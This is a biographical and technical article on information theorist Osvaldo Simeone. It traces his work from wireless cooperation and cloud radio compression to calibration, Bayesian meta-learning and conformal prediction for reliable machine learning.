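# Osvaldo Simeone: career and research, from information theory and wireless to reliable machine learning

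## Training in Milan and wireless research in New Jersey, 2001 to 2017

Osvaldo Simeone is an Italian information theorist whose research began in wireless communication and later turned to the reliability of machine learning. He received an MSc with honours in 2001 and a PhD in 2005 from Politecnico di Milano, both in information engineering, according to his profile at Northeastern University London. He was on the faculty of the New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) from 2006 to 2017 and of King's College London from 2017 to 2025. He is now Professor of Information Engineering at Northeastern University London, where he co-directs the London hub of the university's Institute for Intelligent Networked Systems (INSI). He is also a visiting professor at Aalborg University in Denmark.

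### Information theory and channel capacity

Information theory is the mathematical study of the limits on compressing and transmitting data. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948. Its central quantity for communication is channel capacity, the highest rate at which a sender can transmit data over a noisy link with an error probability as small as desired. For a radio link with Gaussian noise, the standard model, the formula is

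C = log₂(1 + S/(N + I))

S is the power of the wanted signal at the receiver, N is the power of the noise, and I is the power of interference from other transmitters, which the receiver treats as more noise. Capacity is measured in bits per channel use, or bits per transmitted symbol. With a signal of 10, noise of 1 and no interference, capacity is log₂ 11, or 3.46. Interference of 5 reduces it to log₂(1 + 10/6), or 1.42.

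Raising the power of every transmitter in the area does little to increase capacity. With ten times the power, the signal becomes 100 and the interference 50, but capacity rises only to 1.57. In a crowded network, interference from other users limits capacity, and much of Simeone's work at NJIT concerns ways to manage or use their signals.

### From Milan to NJIT

Simeone's earliest awards were for papers on a more basic problem, synchronisation. Radios that share a channel or transmit together must first synchronise their clocks, and a network of sensors or handheld radios may have no master clock. A phase-locked loop compares the timing of an incoming signal with its own clock and corrects the clock by a fraction of the difference. In a distributed version, every radio runs such a loop on its neighbours' pulses. If two clocks start 8 microseconds apart and each closes a quarter of the gap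 in every round, they will be 4 microseconds apart after one round and 2 after the next.

Simeone wrote two papers on such schemes with Umberto Spagnolini of Politecnico di Milano and Yeheskel Bar-Ness of NJIT. Both won best paper awards in 2007, according to Politecnico di Milano's records. The three presented *On pulse-coupled discrete-time phase locked loops for wireless networks* in Helsinki that June at SPAWC, an IEEE workshop on signal processing for wireless. *A resilient synchronization algorithm for wireless ad hoc and sensor networks* won its award in October at WRECOM, a conference on rural and emergency communications.

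At NJIT he belonged to the Center for Wireless Information Processing, according to King's College London's *Osvaldo Simeone* profile. The centre was previously called the Center for Wireless Communications and Signal Processing Research. Its *Activity Report* for 2015–2016 lists five faculty members and more than 20 graduate students, with fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks as the common theme. According to the news page of his website, Simeone took a sabbatical at Imperial College London in the autumn of 2015 and was promoted to full professor in June 2016.

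In January 2016, the IEEE, the largest professional body for electrical engineers, made Simeone a Fellow "for contributions to cooperative cellular systems and cognitive radio networks".

### Cognitive radio and spectrum leasing

Regulators license much of the radio spectrum to particular users, who often leave it idle. A cognitive radio uses this spectrum on terms that protect or benefit the licensed users. In one common version, the unlicensed, or secondary, radio looks for unused spectrum and avoids interfering with the licensed, or primary, user. The primary user gains nothing from this, so it has no reason to welcome it.

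In *Spectrum leasing to cooperating secondary ad hoc networks*, Simeone, Stanojev and colleagues (2008) used the property-rights model, which they described as one where the primary user owns the band and may lease it for a fraction of the time in return for payment. They proposed that the secondary radios leasing the band relay the owner's data instead of paying money.

The exchange runs as follows. The primary transmitter has a message for a receiver that it reaches only weakly. Secondary radios nearby pick up the message and retransmit it together by distributed space-time coding, a technique in which each radio sends a different piece of a common code, so that the copies reinforce one another at the receiver and do not cancel. In return the owner leaves them part of the time slot for their own traffic. Suppose the owner achieves a rate R_d alone and R_c with the relays' help, and gives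 away a fraction λ of the slot. The lease pays when

(1 − λ) R_c > R_d

If relaying triples the owner's rate, the owner gains from any lease shorter than two thirds of the slot. Simeone and colleagues let the owner either maximize its rate or minimize the probability of outage, the failure to sustain a required rate.

In a companion conference paper, Stanojev, Simeone and colleagues (2008) modelled the bargain between the owner and the secondary radios as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move first, knowing how the follower will respond. The owner leads, and the secondary radios follow as a group. The group's payoff is its data rate minus a penalty for the power it uses, so it relays only if the leased time is long enough to make up for that penalty. The owner works out how much relaying power the group would offer for each possible lease, then picks the lease that gives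 the owner the highest rate.

Simeone and colleagues evaluated the scheme through analysis and numerical examples. They studied an ideal case, in which the radios know the state of every channel, and a more practical one, in which the radios know only long-term averages and each relay picks its part of the code at random. They concluded that leasing was a "promising framework".

Other researchers showed that part of the arrangement depended on there being a single channel, on which a secondary radio that relays must also get time for its own data. Tao and Liu (2012), in *Spectrum Leasing and Cooperative Resource Allocation in Cognitive OFDMA Networks*, considered a band divided into many narrow subchannels. They found it best for a secondary radio to use each leased subchannel either to relay or to send its own data, but not both. *Spectrum leasing via cooperative opportunistic routing techniques*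 extended leasing to networks in which a packet makes several hops. Secondary radios there serve as additional relays, and the paper compares four leasing policies that trade the primary network's throughput against its energy use.

### Cooperative cellular systems

In a conventional mobile network, each base station serves the phones in its own cell and treats signals from neighbouring cells as noise. Base stations that cooperate can serve phones in several cells jointly, so they no longer have to treat those signals as noise.

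Suppose there are two cells with one phone in each. Each base station receives its own phone at a power of 10 and the neighbour's phone at a power of 5, with noise of 1. If the stations decode separately, each gets the 1.42 bits per channel use worked out above. If they instead pass what they receive to one computer, it has two mixtures of the same two signals and can separate them. The joint capacity is then 5.81 bits, or 2.90 per phone, in the least favourable case, when all four signal paths are in phase. With the most favourable phases it is 4 bits per phone, which is more than the 3.46 of a link with no interference, because the power each phone delivers to the neighbouring station now counts as signal.

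This idea is behind the title of *Multi-cell MIMO Cooperative Networks: A New Look at Interference*, a December 2010 survey that Simeone co-wrote. MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output) means using several antennas at both ends of a link. The survey won the IEEE Communications Society's Best Tutorial Paper Award in 2015.

The calculation assumes that the stations' signals reach the computer intact, and in practice they do not. A cloud radio access network (C-RAN) is a mobile network whose antennas send their signals to a central computer that processes them jointly. The *Activity Report* of NJIT's Center for Wireless Information Processing describes Simeone's C-RAN project as moving encoding and decoding from the radio units to the operator's "cloud". The links between the radio units and the cloud, known as backhaul, then carry a digitised radio waveform, which takes far more bits than the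 message inside it. These links have a fixed capacity, and small base stations often use ordinary last-mile cables. The waveform must therefore be compressed, which adds an error called quantisation noise.

### Compressing signals together

*Joint Precoding and Multivariate Backhaul Compression* (2013), the paper that best represents this work, is about the downlink, the direction from network to phone. Seok-Hwan Park, who was also at NJIT, wrote it with Simeone, Onur Sahin of the company InterDigital, and Shlomo Shamai of the Technion in Israel.

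In their model a central encoder starts with one coded data stream per phone. It first applies precoding: each antenna is to transmit a weighted mix of all the streams, with weights that make a stream add up at the right phone and fade at the others. It then compresses each base station's mix to fit that station's backhaul link. The base stations merely transmit what arrives. In symbols, the transmitted signal is

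x = As + q

where s holds the data streams, A is the matrix of precoding weights and q is the quantisation noise. Every phone receives the noise of several base stations at once, on top of the signal it wants.

Earlier designs compressed each station's signal separately, so the quantisation errors at different stations were independent. Park and colleagues compressed the signals jointly, a technique called multivariate compression, and correlated the errors so that they partly cancel at the phones. If a phone receives two base stations equally well, each with quantisation noise of power σ², independent errors give a total noise power of 2σ². Errors with correlation ρ give 2σ²(1 + ρ), so a correlation of −0.5 halves the total to σ².

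This requires extra backhaul capacity because the encoder must find a pair of compressed signals that fit both the original and each other. The increase is −log₂(1 − ρ²) bits per channel use over the two links combined, or 0.42 bits for ρ = −0.5. Halving the noise by finer independent compression would take about one more bit on each link, or two in all.

The choice is harder with several phones. The same correlation would raise the noise by half for a phone that receives the second station's signal with its sign reversed. Park and colleagues therefore optimised the precoding weights and the noise correlations together, to maximise the phones' total data rate within the limits on power and backhaul. The best solution is hard to find because the objective is not convex. Their algorithm replaces the terms that make it non-convex with linear approximations, solves the easier problem, and repeats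 from the new point. It converges to a stationary point, where no small change helps, though a better solution may exist elsewhere.

They also had to make joint compression practical, since searching over the signals of all base stations at once becomes unmanageable as the network grows. Their method handles the stations one at a time. The encoder compresses the first station's signal in the usual way. For the second, it uses the precoded signal and the first station's compressed signal to estimate what the second station should send, then compresses that estimate. It repeats this for each remaining station, and the resulting compression errors have the planned correlations. In theory, the method covers only certain divisions of capacity among the links, but in all their numerical tests the optimal design used one of these.

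The tests used three cells with one active phone in each. In the main set, each base station had two antennas, each phone had one, and channel strengths varied at random. Each station's backhaul carried 2 bits per channel use, so no scheme could deliver more than 6 in total. As transmit power rose, only the joint design with multivariate compression approached that limit. More elaborate precoding helped only at intermediate power, so performance at high power depended on the quality of the compression.

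The advantage became negligible when the backhaul was ample. It was also small when little signal crossed between cells, because a phone that receives only one station has no second error to offset the first. In a simpler model with fixed channels, a rival scheme called reverse compute-and-forward, in which the phones decode combinations of messages, performed best at moderate backhaul capacities. Park and colleagues noted that its performance is very sensitive to the exact channel values.

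*Performance Evaluation of Multiterminal Backhaul Compression for Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2013), by the same four authors, moved from the three-cell model to simulations on standard cellular models, which are closer to a city network. It reported gains of more than 60 percent in cell-edge throughput, the data rate of the worst-placed users, in both the uplink (phone to network) and the downlink. In the uplink, neighbouring base stations receive overlapping signals, so the central computer can use one station's signal to help reconstruct another's, and each station can send fewer bits. The gains are consistent with the theory, since interference hurts cell-edge users most.

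The joint precoding paper won the 2018 IEEE Signal Processing Best Paper Award, after Simeone had left NJIT. He also shared the 2017 Best Paper Award of the *Journal of Communications and Networks*. In 2019 the IEEE Communications Society gave its tutorial prize to *Energy harvesting wireless communications*, a March 2015 review he wrote with Sennur Ulukus and five others. The review covers radios that run on energy gathered from their surroundings and so must plan their transmissions around an uncertain supply.

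### From cloud to fog: the ERC grant

Centralisation adds delay because every request must travel to the cloud and back. By 2015 Simeone was working on a compromise called the fog radio access network, in which base stations at the edge have some storage and computing power. A station that already holds a popular video can send it immediately, while the cloud handles everything else and coordinates transmissions to limit interference.

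Neighbouring stations that store the same files can transmit them jointly and control interference, but because storage is finite, they hold less of the catalogue between them than if they stored different files. Simeone and Ravi Tandon of the University of Arizona set out to measure such trade-offs by the worst-case delivery time, counting both the delay on the link from the cloud and the delay over the air. The NJIT centre describes the method as a search for matching bounds, which means finding a scheme that achieves a certain delay and proving that no scheme can do much better.

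In a parallel project, Simeone worked with Gesualdo Scutari of Purdue University on offloading demanding tasks, such as object recognition, from phones to a nearby base station. The US National Science Foundation gave $249,848 for the work over three years from September 2015. Offloading saves the energy of computing on the phone but uses energy and time on the radio link, so whether it is worthwhile depends on both the computation and the link.

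Simeone combined these lines of research in a project funded by a Consolidator grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which he received in November 2016, nine years before his ERC Advanced grant. Consolidator grants go to researchers about seven to twelve years past their doctorate. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists the project as number 725731, *FOG-aided wireless networks for communication, cacHing and cOmputing: theoRetical and algorithmic fouNdations*, whose capitals spell FOGHORN. As the title indicates, the project aimed to develop a theory of fog networks and algorithms to run them.

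The early publications listed in CORDIS are about wireless networks. In 2017 Avik Sengupta, Tandon and Simeone published *Fog-Aided Wireless Networks for Content Delivery: Fundamental Latency Tradeoffs*, and papers followed on caching when the popularity of files changes and on base stations with several antennas. Others dealt with networks that must carry urgent short messages and ordinary broadband traffic on the same frequencies. From 2018 the list also includes *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers*, Simeone's first monograph on machine learning, and papers with Bipin Rajendran on brain-inspired neural networks. By 2021 machine learning accounts for most of the entries.

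## King's College London and the turn to machine learning, from 2017

The ERC grant for fog networks, which Simeone held at King's, also supported his first book on machine learning. The book uses probability and information theory, the tools of his wireless research. Over the next few years, his group used the same tools to study how far an engineer can trust the confidence a trained model assigns to its answers.

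### Two books for engineers

Simeone wrote *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) because colleagues and students often asked him where an engineer should start, and he was dissatisfied with answering with a list of long books. The monograph grew out of lecture notes for a course at NJIT and is about 230 pages long. It is for researchers who know probability and linear algebra. Some knowledge of information theory helps but is not required. *MIT Technology Review* highlighted the monograph in September 2017.

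It treats learning as fitting probability distributions. To predict tomorrow's temperature from today's measurements, for example, a program learns a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on those measurements. Simeone calls the result a "profile of beliefs" over the possible answers, from which an engineer can read both a best guess and its uncertainty.

Simeone argues for studying machine learning by comparing it with conventional engineering, in which experts study a problem, build a mathematical model of it and derive an algorithm from the model. With machine learning, they collect a large data set, choose a general-purpose model and an objective, and train the model on the data. He recommends this when expert modelling would cost too much or take too long, or when the problem is too complex to model in full. The drawbacks are that performance usually falls short of the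 optimum and the solutions are hard to interpret. He takes his criteria for suitable tasks from earlier literature: clear inputs and goals, plenty of data, some tolerance for error, a pattern that changes slowly and no need for long chains of reasoning. The last criterion fitted the systems of 2017 but no longer holds.

Simeone expanded the monograph into a full textbook, *Machine Learning for Engineers*, while teaching at King's, and Cambridge University Press published it in 2022. He introduces entropy and other information measures in chapter 3, before training any model on data. The chapters on variational inference, information-theoretic learning and Bayesian learning fill about 130 of some 575 pages, compared with about 20 for the sections on neural networks in the classification chapter. In the preface, Simeone describes deep learning as "merely" a particularly effective way to define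 and train one class of models. His examples are small enough for a student to program without specialised libraries.

The opening chapter emphasizes guarantees more than the monograph did. An engineer who derives an algorithm from a mathematical model can prove how well it will perform if the model is right. For a trained model, the engineer has only statistical evidence from a simulator or from data held back from training, and this evidence is reliable only to the extent that the data are representative. Simeone therefore advises using machine learning only when no adequate model or algorithm exists, enough data are available, and conditions stay stable long enough to collect data, train and deploy. The application must also not require model-based guarantees or explanations of individual decisions.

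In the same chapter, he described the algorithm that the UK government used to predict students' marks in 2020 as "a single, poorly thought-out, formula". He called face-recognition tools notoriously inaccurate and biased, and argued that engineers need to work alongside regulators and social scientists. In 2022, he thought general AI was a long way off and would need more than machine learning.

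### Calibration and Bayesian learning

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Researchers usually summarize such gaps with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If the same model makes another 100 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 58 right, its expected calibration error is (0.20 + 0.02)/2, or 0.11.

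A model can be well calibrated without being very accurate. If it makes every prediction with 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its calibration error is zero, and its user at least knows how far to rely on it.

Overconfidence often comes from scarce data. Conventional training, which statisticians call frequentist, looks for the single setting of the model's parameters that best fits the data. When there is little data, many settings fit about equally well but disagree about new cases, and conventional training keeps only one of them. Bayesian learning keeps them all, weights each by its plausibility and averages their predictions:

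p(y|x, D) = ∫ p(y|x, θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Here x is the input, y a possible answer, D the training data and θ a setting of the parameters. The weight p(θ|D), called the posterior, is the plausibility of a setting given the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the prior p(θ), the setting's plausibility beforehand, multiplied by p(D|θ), the probability of the data under that setting.

Suppose that only two settings are plausible, and equally so. For a new input, the first gives a particular answer a probability of 0.99 and the second gives it 0.31. Conventional training selects one setting, and if it selects the first, the answer appears nearly certain. Bayesian learning averages the two probabilities, weighting each by the plausibility of its setting, which gives 0.65. If further data made the first setting three times as plausible as the second, the weights would become 0.75 and 0.25, and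 the average would rise to 0.82.

### Free energy

A neural network has far too many parameters for anyone to compute this integral exactly. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(θ), typically an independent Gaussian for each parameter, and adjusts q to minimise a quantity called the free energy:

F(q) = E_q[L(θ)] + KL(q‖p)

L(θ) is the total loss on the training data, −log p(D|θ), and the first term is its average over settings of θ drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under q of log(q/p), which measures how far q is from the prior p. Minimizing the first term alone would concentrate q on the single best-fitting setting, as in conventional training, while the second term pulls q toward the prior.

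For a parameter whose prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, narrowing q to a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same mean adds 1.8 to the divergence. This is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected loss by more than 1.8. Because the loss is summed over the training examples, q stays wide when there are few examples and narrows as more arrive.

This turns out to be the right trade-off, because the free energy also equals

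F(q) = KL(q‖p(θ|D)) − log p(D)

The last term does not depend on q, so minimising the free energy brings q as close to the true posterior as the chosen family of distributions allows.

Both terms can be interpreted as numbers of bits in Shannon's theory. An ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store an outcome of probability p, so the loss is the number of bits needed to store the training data using the model. The divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to describe a draw from q with a code designed for the prior. In the textbook, Simeone presents free energy as the main example of an information measure that learning methods optimise. Simeone also gave a talk, *Free Energy Minimization: Information-Theoretic Fundamentals and Applications*, in December 2021.

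### Learning to receive from a few pilots

His group tested these ideas on demodulation, the step in which a radio receiver identifies the symbol the transmitter sent. The channel weakens and rotates the signal and adds noise, so the transmitter first sends pilots, which are symbols known in advance at the receiver. A cheap sensor that sends short packets can include only a few pilots, and its imperfect electronics distort the signal further, so the receiver must learn to demodulate from very little data.

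The group turned to meta-learning, in which the receiver uses pilots from earlier devices to find a good starting point for training. A few adjustments on a new device's pilots then produce a working demodulator. *Learning to Demodulate from Few Pilots via Offline and Online Meta-Learning* (Sangwoo Park, Jang and colleagues, 2019) began with a toy problem in which the transmitter chose among four amplitudes and the channel either kept or flipped the signal's sign. The receiver had data from 20 earlier devices and a single pilot from the new one.

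Neither training on that pilot alone nor pooling the data from all devices brought the error rate below 25%. Pooling fails because half of the earlier channels flip the sign, so the same received signal can stand for opposite symbols. Two of the four meta-learning methods came close to the best possible demodulator, which gets about 3 symbols in 10,000 wrong. In a more realistic test, however, conventional learning could do better than meta-learning once the new device sent enough pilots, because the starting point learned from other devices had by then become a handicap.

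These demodulators adapted quickly but tended to be overconfident. In *Bayesian Active Meta-Learning for Reliable and Efficient AI-Based Demodulation* (2021), Cohen, Park and colleagues therefore had the receiver learn a prior from earlier transmissions and update it on the new pilots by minimising free energy. They simulated 16-QAM, a scheme with 16 possible symbols, over a randomly varying channel with a distorting transmitter and a signal about 63 times as strong as the noise (18 decibels). The demodulator was a small neural network with hidden layers of 10, 30 and 30 units, and the Bayesian version averaged the predictions of 100 such networks drawn from q. They tested it on 50 new frames, or packets, each with 8 pilots and 4,000 data symbols.

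Eight pilots cover only half of the 16 symbols, so conventional training could not get its error rate below 50%. This was worse than a standard receiver that estimates the channel by formula and ignores the distortion. Frequentist and Bayesian meta-learning both beat the standard receiver, and the Bayesian version made slightly fewer errors and had a lower calibration error than the frequentist one. After learning from 16 earlier frames, the frequentist demodulator was generally overconfident, while the Bayesian demodulator's confidence closely matched its accuracy.

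The Bayesian demodulator runs 100 networks for each received symbol, so it needs 100 times the computation. Its calibration also got worse as the number of earlier frames grew, which Cohen and colleagues thought might be a sign of overfitting to those frames. They wanted calibrated confidences mainly because the error-correcting decoder, the next stage of a receiver, relies on them, but they left testing the effect on the decoder to future work.

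A second experiment tested equalisation, the related task of undoing the channel's effect on the signal. Here the receiver selected which channel conditions to simulate for its training. It searched for the parameter settings that were least likely given its training so far, then simulated the channels that matched them. This took far fewer frames than choosing channels at random.

Bayesian averaging carries no guarantee if the prior or the model is wrong. *Calibrating AI Models for Few-Shot Demodulation via Conformal Prediction* (Cohen, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead uses conformal prediction, whose guarantee does not depend on a correct model of the channel. Simeone, Lisha Chen and four others reviewed the work on meta-learning in *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022). By 2024 Matteo Zecchin, Kai Yu and Simeone, all at King's College London, were building receivers from transformers,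 the type of network behind large language models. Such a receiver takes the pilots as examples in its input and adapts to a new channel without retraining, an ability known as in-context learning.

### Brain-inspired and quantum computing

In the acknowledgements of his textbook, Simeone credits Bipin Rajendran, now Professor of Intelligent Computing Systems at King's, with motivating him to look into probabilistic machine learning. The two work together on spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses, as brain cells do. A neuron that receives no pulses has little to compute, which saves energy. An early joint paper from 2017 is about training such networks with first-to-spike decoding, in which the first output neuron to fire determines the answer, so the network can stop early. Their later papers include hardware designs such as Xpikeformer, which combines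 analogue and digital circuits to run spiking transformers.

In October 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, awarded Rajendran, Simeone and Kai Xu a multimillion-pound grant for AI training research. The target is to cut the cost of developing complex models by a factor of a thousand, according to King's College London's *King's engineers awarded prestigious grant to make AI more energy efficient* (2024). Simeone called current ways of fine-tuning large models "hardly sustainable". The standard training method, backpropagation, sends error signals backwards through the network to correct its connections. The team plans to replace it with algorithms modelled on the brain, where synapses transmit in only one direction. It is also designing circuits that compute where the data are stored, because moving data between memory and processor takes time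 and energy.

He has also written two books on quantum information. *An Introduction to Quantum Machine Learning for Engineers* (Simeone, 2022) covers quantum bits, gates, measurement and computation in its first five chapters, then introduces machine learning in the sixth with parametrised quantum circuits. An ordinary computer tunes the settings of these circuits to reduce a loss function, much as it would tune the weights of a neural network.

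*Classical and Quantum Information Theory*, which Cambridge University Press published in February 2026, is closer to his original field. This introductory textbook alternates between classical and quantum systems and includes over 400 examples. Northeastern University lists uncertainty, correlation and entanglement (a form of correlation that only quantum systems have) among the book's core topics.

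### Leadership and awards

At King's, Simeone directed the King's Communications, Learning and Information Processing (KCLIP) lab. Kfir Cohen was a doctoral student there, and the lab lists Sangwoo Park and Hyeryung Jang among its former postdoctoral fellows. Simeone's King's profile page also links him to the Centre for Intelligent Information Processing Systems, whose subjects range from nanoscale hardware to quantum information.

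The IEEE Information Theory Society made him a Distinguished Lecturer for 2017 and 2018, and he was elected to its Board of Governors in October 2022. A King's College London biography from 2022 or later lists three other IEEE roles: chair of the Information Theory Society's UK and Ireland chapter, chair of the Signal Processing Society's technical committee on communications and networking, and Distinguished Lecturer of the Communications Society. The Information Theory Society named the UK and Ireland chapter its Chapter of the Year in June 2022. In July 2023 he joined the editorial board of the *IEEE Journal on Selected Areas in Communications*.

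Simeone shared two more IEEE paper prizes in this period. He received the Jack Neubauer Memorial Award, for the best systems paper in the *IEEE Transactions on Vehicular Technology*, in June 2021 and the Communications Society's Outstanding Paper Award in April 2022.

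## Statistical guarantees for AI predictions, from 2022

In December 2022 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a UK public funding body, awarded Simeone a £1 million Open Fellowship for work on trustworthy AI. According to King's College London's *King's engineers awarded prestigious research fellowships to make AI more trustworthy* (2022), he planned to design reliable AI systems for mobile wireless devices that would let users control how much information they share with the cloud and how much energy they spend on computing and communication. Samsung AI Centre, Intel and InterDigital supported the project.

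Its title, *Engineering Networked Machine Learning via Meta-Free Energy Minimisation*, refers to the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience in which agents adjust their internal models to minimise their surprise at the data they receive. Simeone said that, under this principle, intelligence is a matter of quantifying uncertainty, budgeting resources and decentralising. He contrasted it with the dominant model of AI, "largely driven by a pursuit of accuracy" through centralised algorithms that use large amounts of data and resources. In a joint statement, he and Rajendran, who won a separate fellowship for brain-inspired computing, called it "imperative" to address the challenges of AI's trustworthiness and sustainability.

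The fellowship has also funded much of the group's work on conformal prediction.

### When the assumed model is wrong

Bayesian learning guarantees calibration only if the assumed model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters describes how the data arise. In *Calibrating AI Models for Wireless Communications via Conformal Prediction*, Cohen, Park and colleagues (2022) argued that wireless systems easily violate this condition. Small devices can run only small neural networks, which may be too simple for the task. For continuous quantities, engineers usually assume a distribution with a single peak, such as a Gaussian, but the real distribution may have several.

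Suppose a quantity is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and the model is a Gaussian. With plenty of data, Bayesian learning converges to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model then gives a 50% probability to values between −0.67 and 0.67, where the quantity never falls. More data do not help, because a Gaussian has a single peak whatever its parameters.

Jiayi Huang, a doctoral student of Simeone's at King's, worked with him and Sangwoo Park to make Bayesian learning more robust. Their version adds a penalty for miscalibration to the free energy, trains the model to be less confident on unfamiliar kinds of input, and lets it abstain where its confidence is likely to be wrong. It improved calibration in tests on image classification. Even so, in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) classed Bayesian learning as a best-effort method with only "empirical reliability",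 and reserved "certified reliability" for methods that come with a proof, such as conformal prediction.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns any model's output into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the method in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. If α is the error rate the user will tolerate, the set C(x) for an input x must satisfy

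P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The set's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true answer y. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes in three steps the version that needs the least computation, split conformal prediction.

The engineer first sets aside some labelled cases, called calibration data, and trains the model on the rest. The engineer then scores how badly the model did on each calibration case. One common score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the true answer, so a confident correct prediction scores near 0 and a confident mistake near 1. With m calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(m + 1)⌉, counting from the smallest, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 cases and a 10% error target, the position is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest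 score. For each new input, the prediction set contains every possible answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information, so the guarantee holds whatever the model's quality or the distribution of the data. When the true answer's score for a new case is ranked with the 99 calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the true answer. Ties can only raise the coverage.

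A better model gives smaller sets. Cohen and colleagues describe an unlicensed radio that must choose the best of four channels. One model gives the channels probabilities of 90%, 2%, 5% and 3%, and another gives 30%, 20%, 25% and 25%. Both favour the first channel. If the threshold is 0.85 in each case, the set contains every channel with a probability of at least 15%, which means one channel for the first model and all four for the second. The radio could reasonably transmit in the first case but wait in the second to avoid interfering with licensed users.

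The method also needs at least nine calibration cases for a 10% target and 99 for a 1% target. With only eight cases and a 10% target, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, which does not exist, so the set must include every possible answer.

### Tests on wireless receivers

Simeone's group applied this method to communications. Cohen and colleagues believed they were the first to use it in designing AI for communication systems. The colleagues included Shlomo Shamai, who also co-wrote Simeone's work on cloud radio. They tested the method on three tasks with a coverage target of 90%. For comparison, they used "naïve" sets, built as if the model's own confidence were accurate. For a choice among symbols, for example, they added the most probable symbols to the set until the probabilities summed to 90%.

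The most controlled test was demodulation, the task from the group's earlier Bayesian work. The transmitter chose among eight symbols and distorted them slightly, the channel rotated them by a random angle, and the signal was about three times as strong as the noise. Cohen and colleagues trained a small neural network both conventionally and by a Bayesian method that averages 20 networks. They repeated the experiment on 50 simulated channels with 100 test symbols each.

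With few pilots, the naïve sets fell short of 90% coverage, even with Bayesian training. The conformal sets all exceeded 90% because they were larger, and they shrank as the number of pilots grew. Bayesian training complemented conformal prediction's coverage guarantee by supplying better scores, which generally made the conformal sets smaller.

Splitting the data is wasteful when there are few pilots, because the model trains on only some of them. Cohen and colleagues therefore also tried cross-validation, which trains several models, each on all but one part of the data, and scores each pilot with a model that was not trained on it. This gave smaller prediction sets than splitting. Leaving out one pilot at a time gave the smallest sets but required training one model per pilot. Cross-validation has a weaker theoretical guarantee, only about 80% coverage for a 10% error target, but the measured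 coverage stayed above 90%.

In the second task, a receiver identified which of 24 modulation schemes a signal used. A radio that shares spectrum can use this information to tell whether a licensed user is transmitting. The model had 4,800 labelled signals from a public data set. Cohen and colleagues ran 32 trials with 1,000 test signals each. The naïve sets missed the target coverage on average, and their coverage varied widely between trials. The conformal sets met the target, and their coverage varied less. With as few as six models, cross-validation gave smaller sets than splitting.

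The third task was to predict the strength of the next received signal from real measurements, and here exchangeability is hard to defend. Signal strength drifts as people and objects move. Cohen and colleagues used online conformal prediction, a version for data that arrive in sequence, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, among others, had developed. It widens or narrows the model's interval according to a number θ, which it updates after every prediction:

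θ ← θ + γ(err − α)

The error err is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the steps. With the experiment's values, γ = 0.03 and α = 0.1, a miss raises θ by 0.027 and a hit lowers it by 0.003. These changes cancel out when there are nine hits for every miss, which is 90% coverage. On both data sets in the study, the naïve intervals failed to reach the target, while the online method converged to 90% with intervals only about 8% wider. The rule controls only the long-run share of misses, so several can still occur in a row.

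### Choosing reliable settings

A deployed system also depends on settings that an engineer chooses, known as hyperparameters, such as the rules for scheduling a network's traffic or the wording of a prompt for a language model. An engineer who tries 50 prompts and keeps the one with the best test results may have picked one that did well by chance. Learn-Then-Test, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats each candidate as a hypothesis and certifies it only if the evidence of its reliability is strong enough. But the engineer must fix the number of tests in advance.

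*Adaptive Learn-Then-Test* describes a more flexible version that Zecchin developed with Simeone. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2025. For each candidate, the method keeps a running measure of evidence called an e-process, which behaves like the money of a gambler betting that the candidate is reliable. If the candidate is unreliable, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds at every moment, so the engineer can look at the results after each round, drop weak candidates and stop early. Doing the same with conventional p-values would invalidate them. A further correction controls the errors across all candidates.

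Zecchin and Simeone tested the method on wireless network policies, strategies learned from recorded data, and prompts. With the same number of tests, it identified more of the reliable prompts than the original method did. It also found shorter prompts, which take less computation to run.

Testing still needs labelled data, and human labels are expensive. Developers often ask a language model to judge the outputs instead, but its scores may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, an existing statistical method, corrects the bias with a small number of human labels. If a judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.80, and its scores are on average 0.06 too high on 200 answers that people have also marked, the corrected estimate is 0.74. If the judge's errors vary too much from answer to answer, the correction is so uncertain that the human labels alone would give a better estimate.

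*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (Park, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) addresses this by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the judge as the data come in. If the judge proves too inaccurate, the method reverts to human labels. The method can, for example, find the most compressed version of a language model that loses at most 10% of the original's performance. Park and colleagues confirmed its reliability and efficiency in experiments on compression, prompts, and how much computation a model should use for reasoning. NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight (about the top 3%) in 2025.

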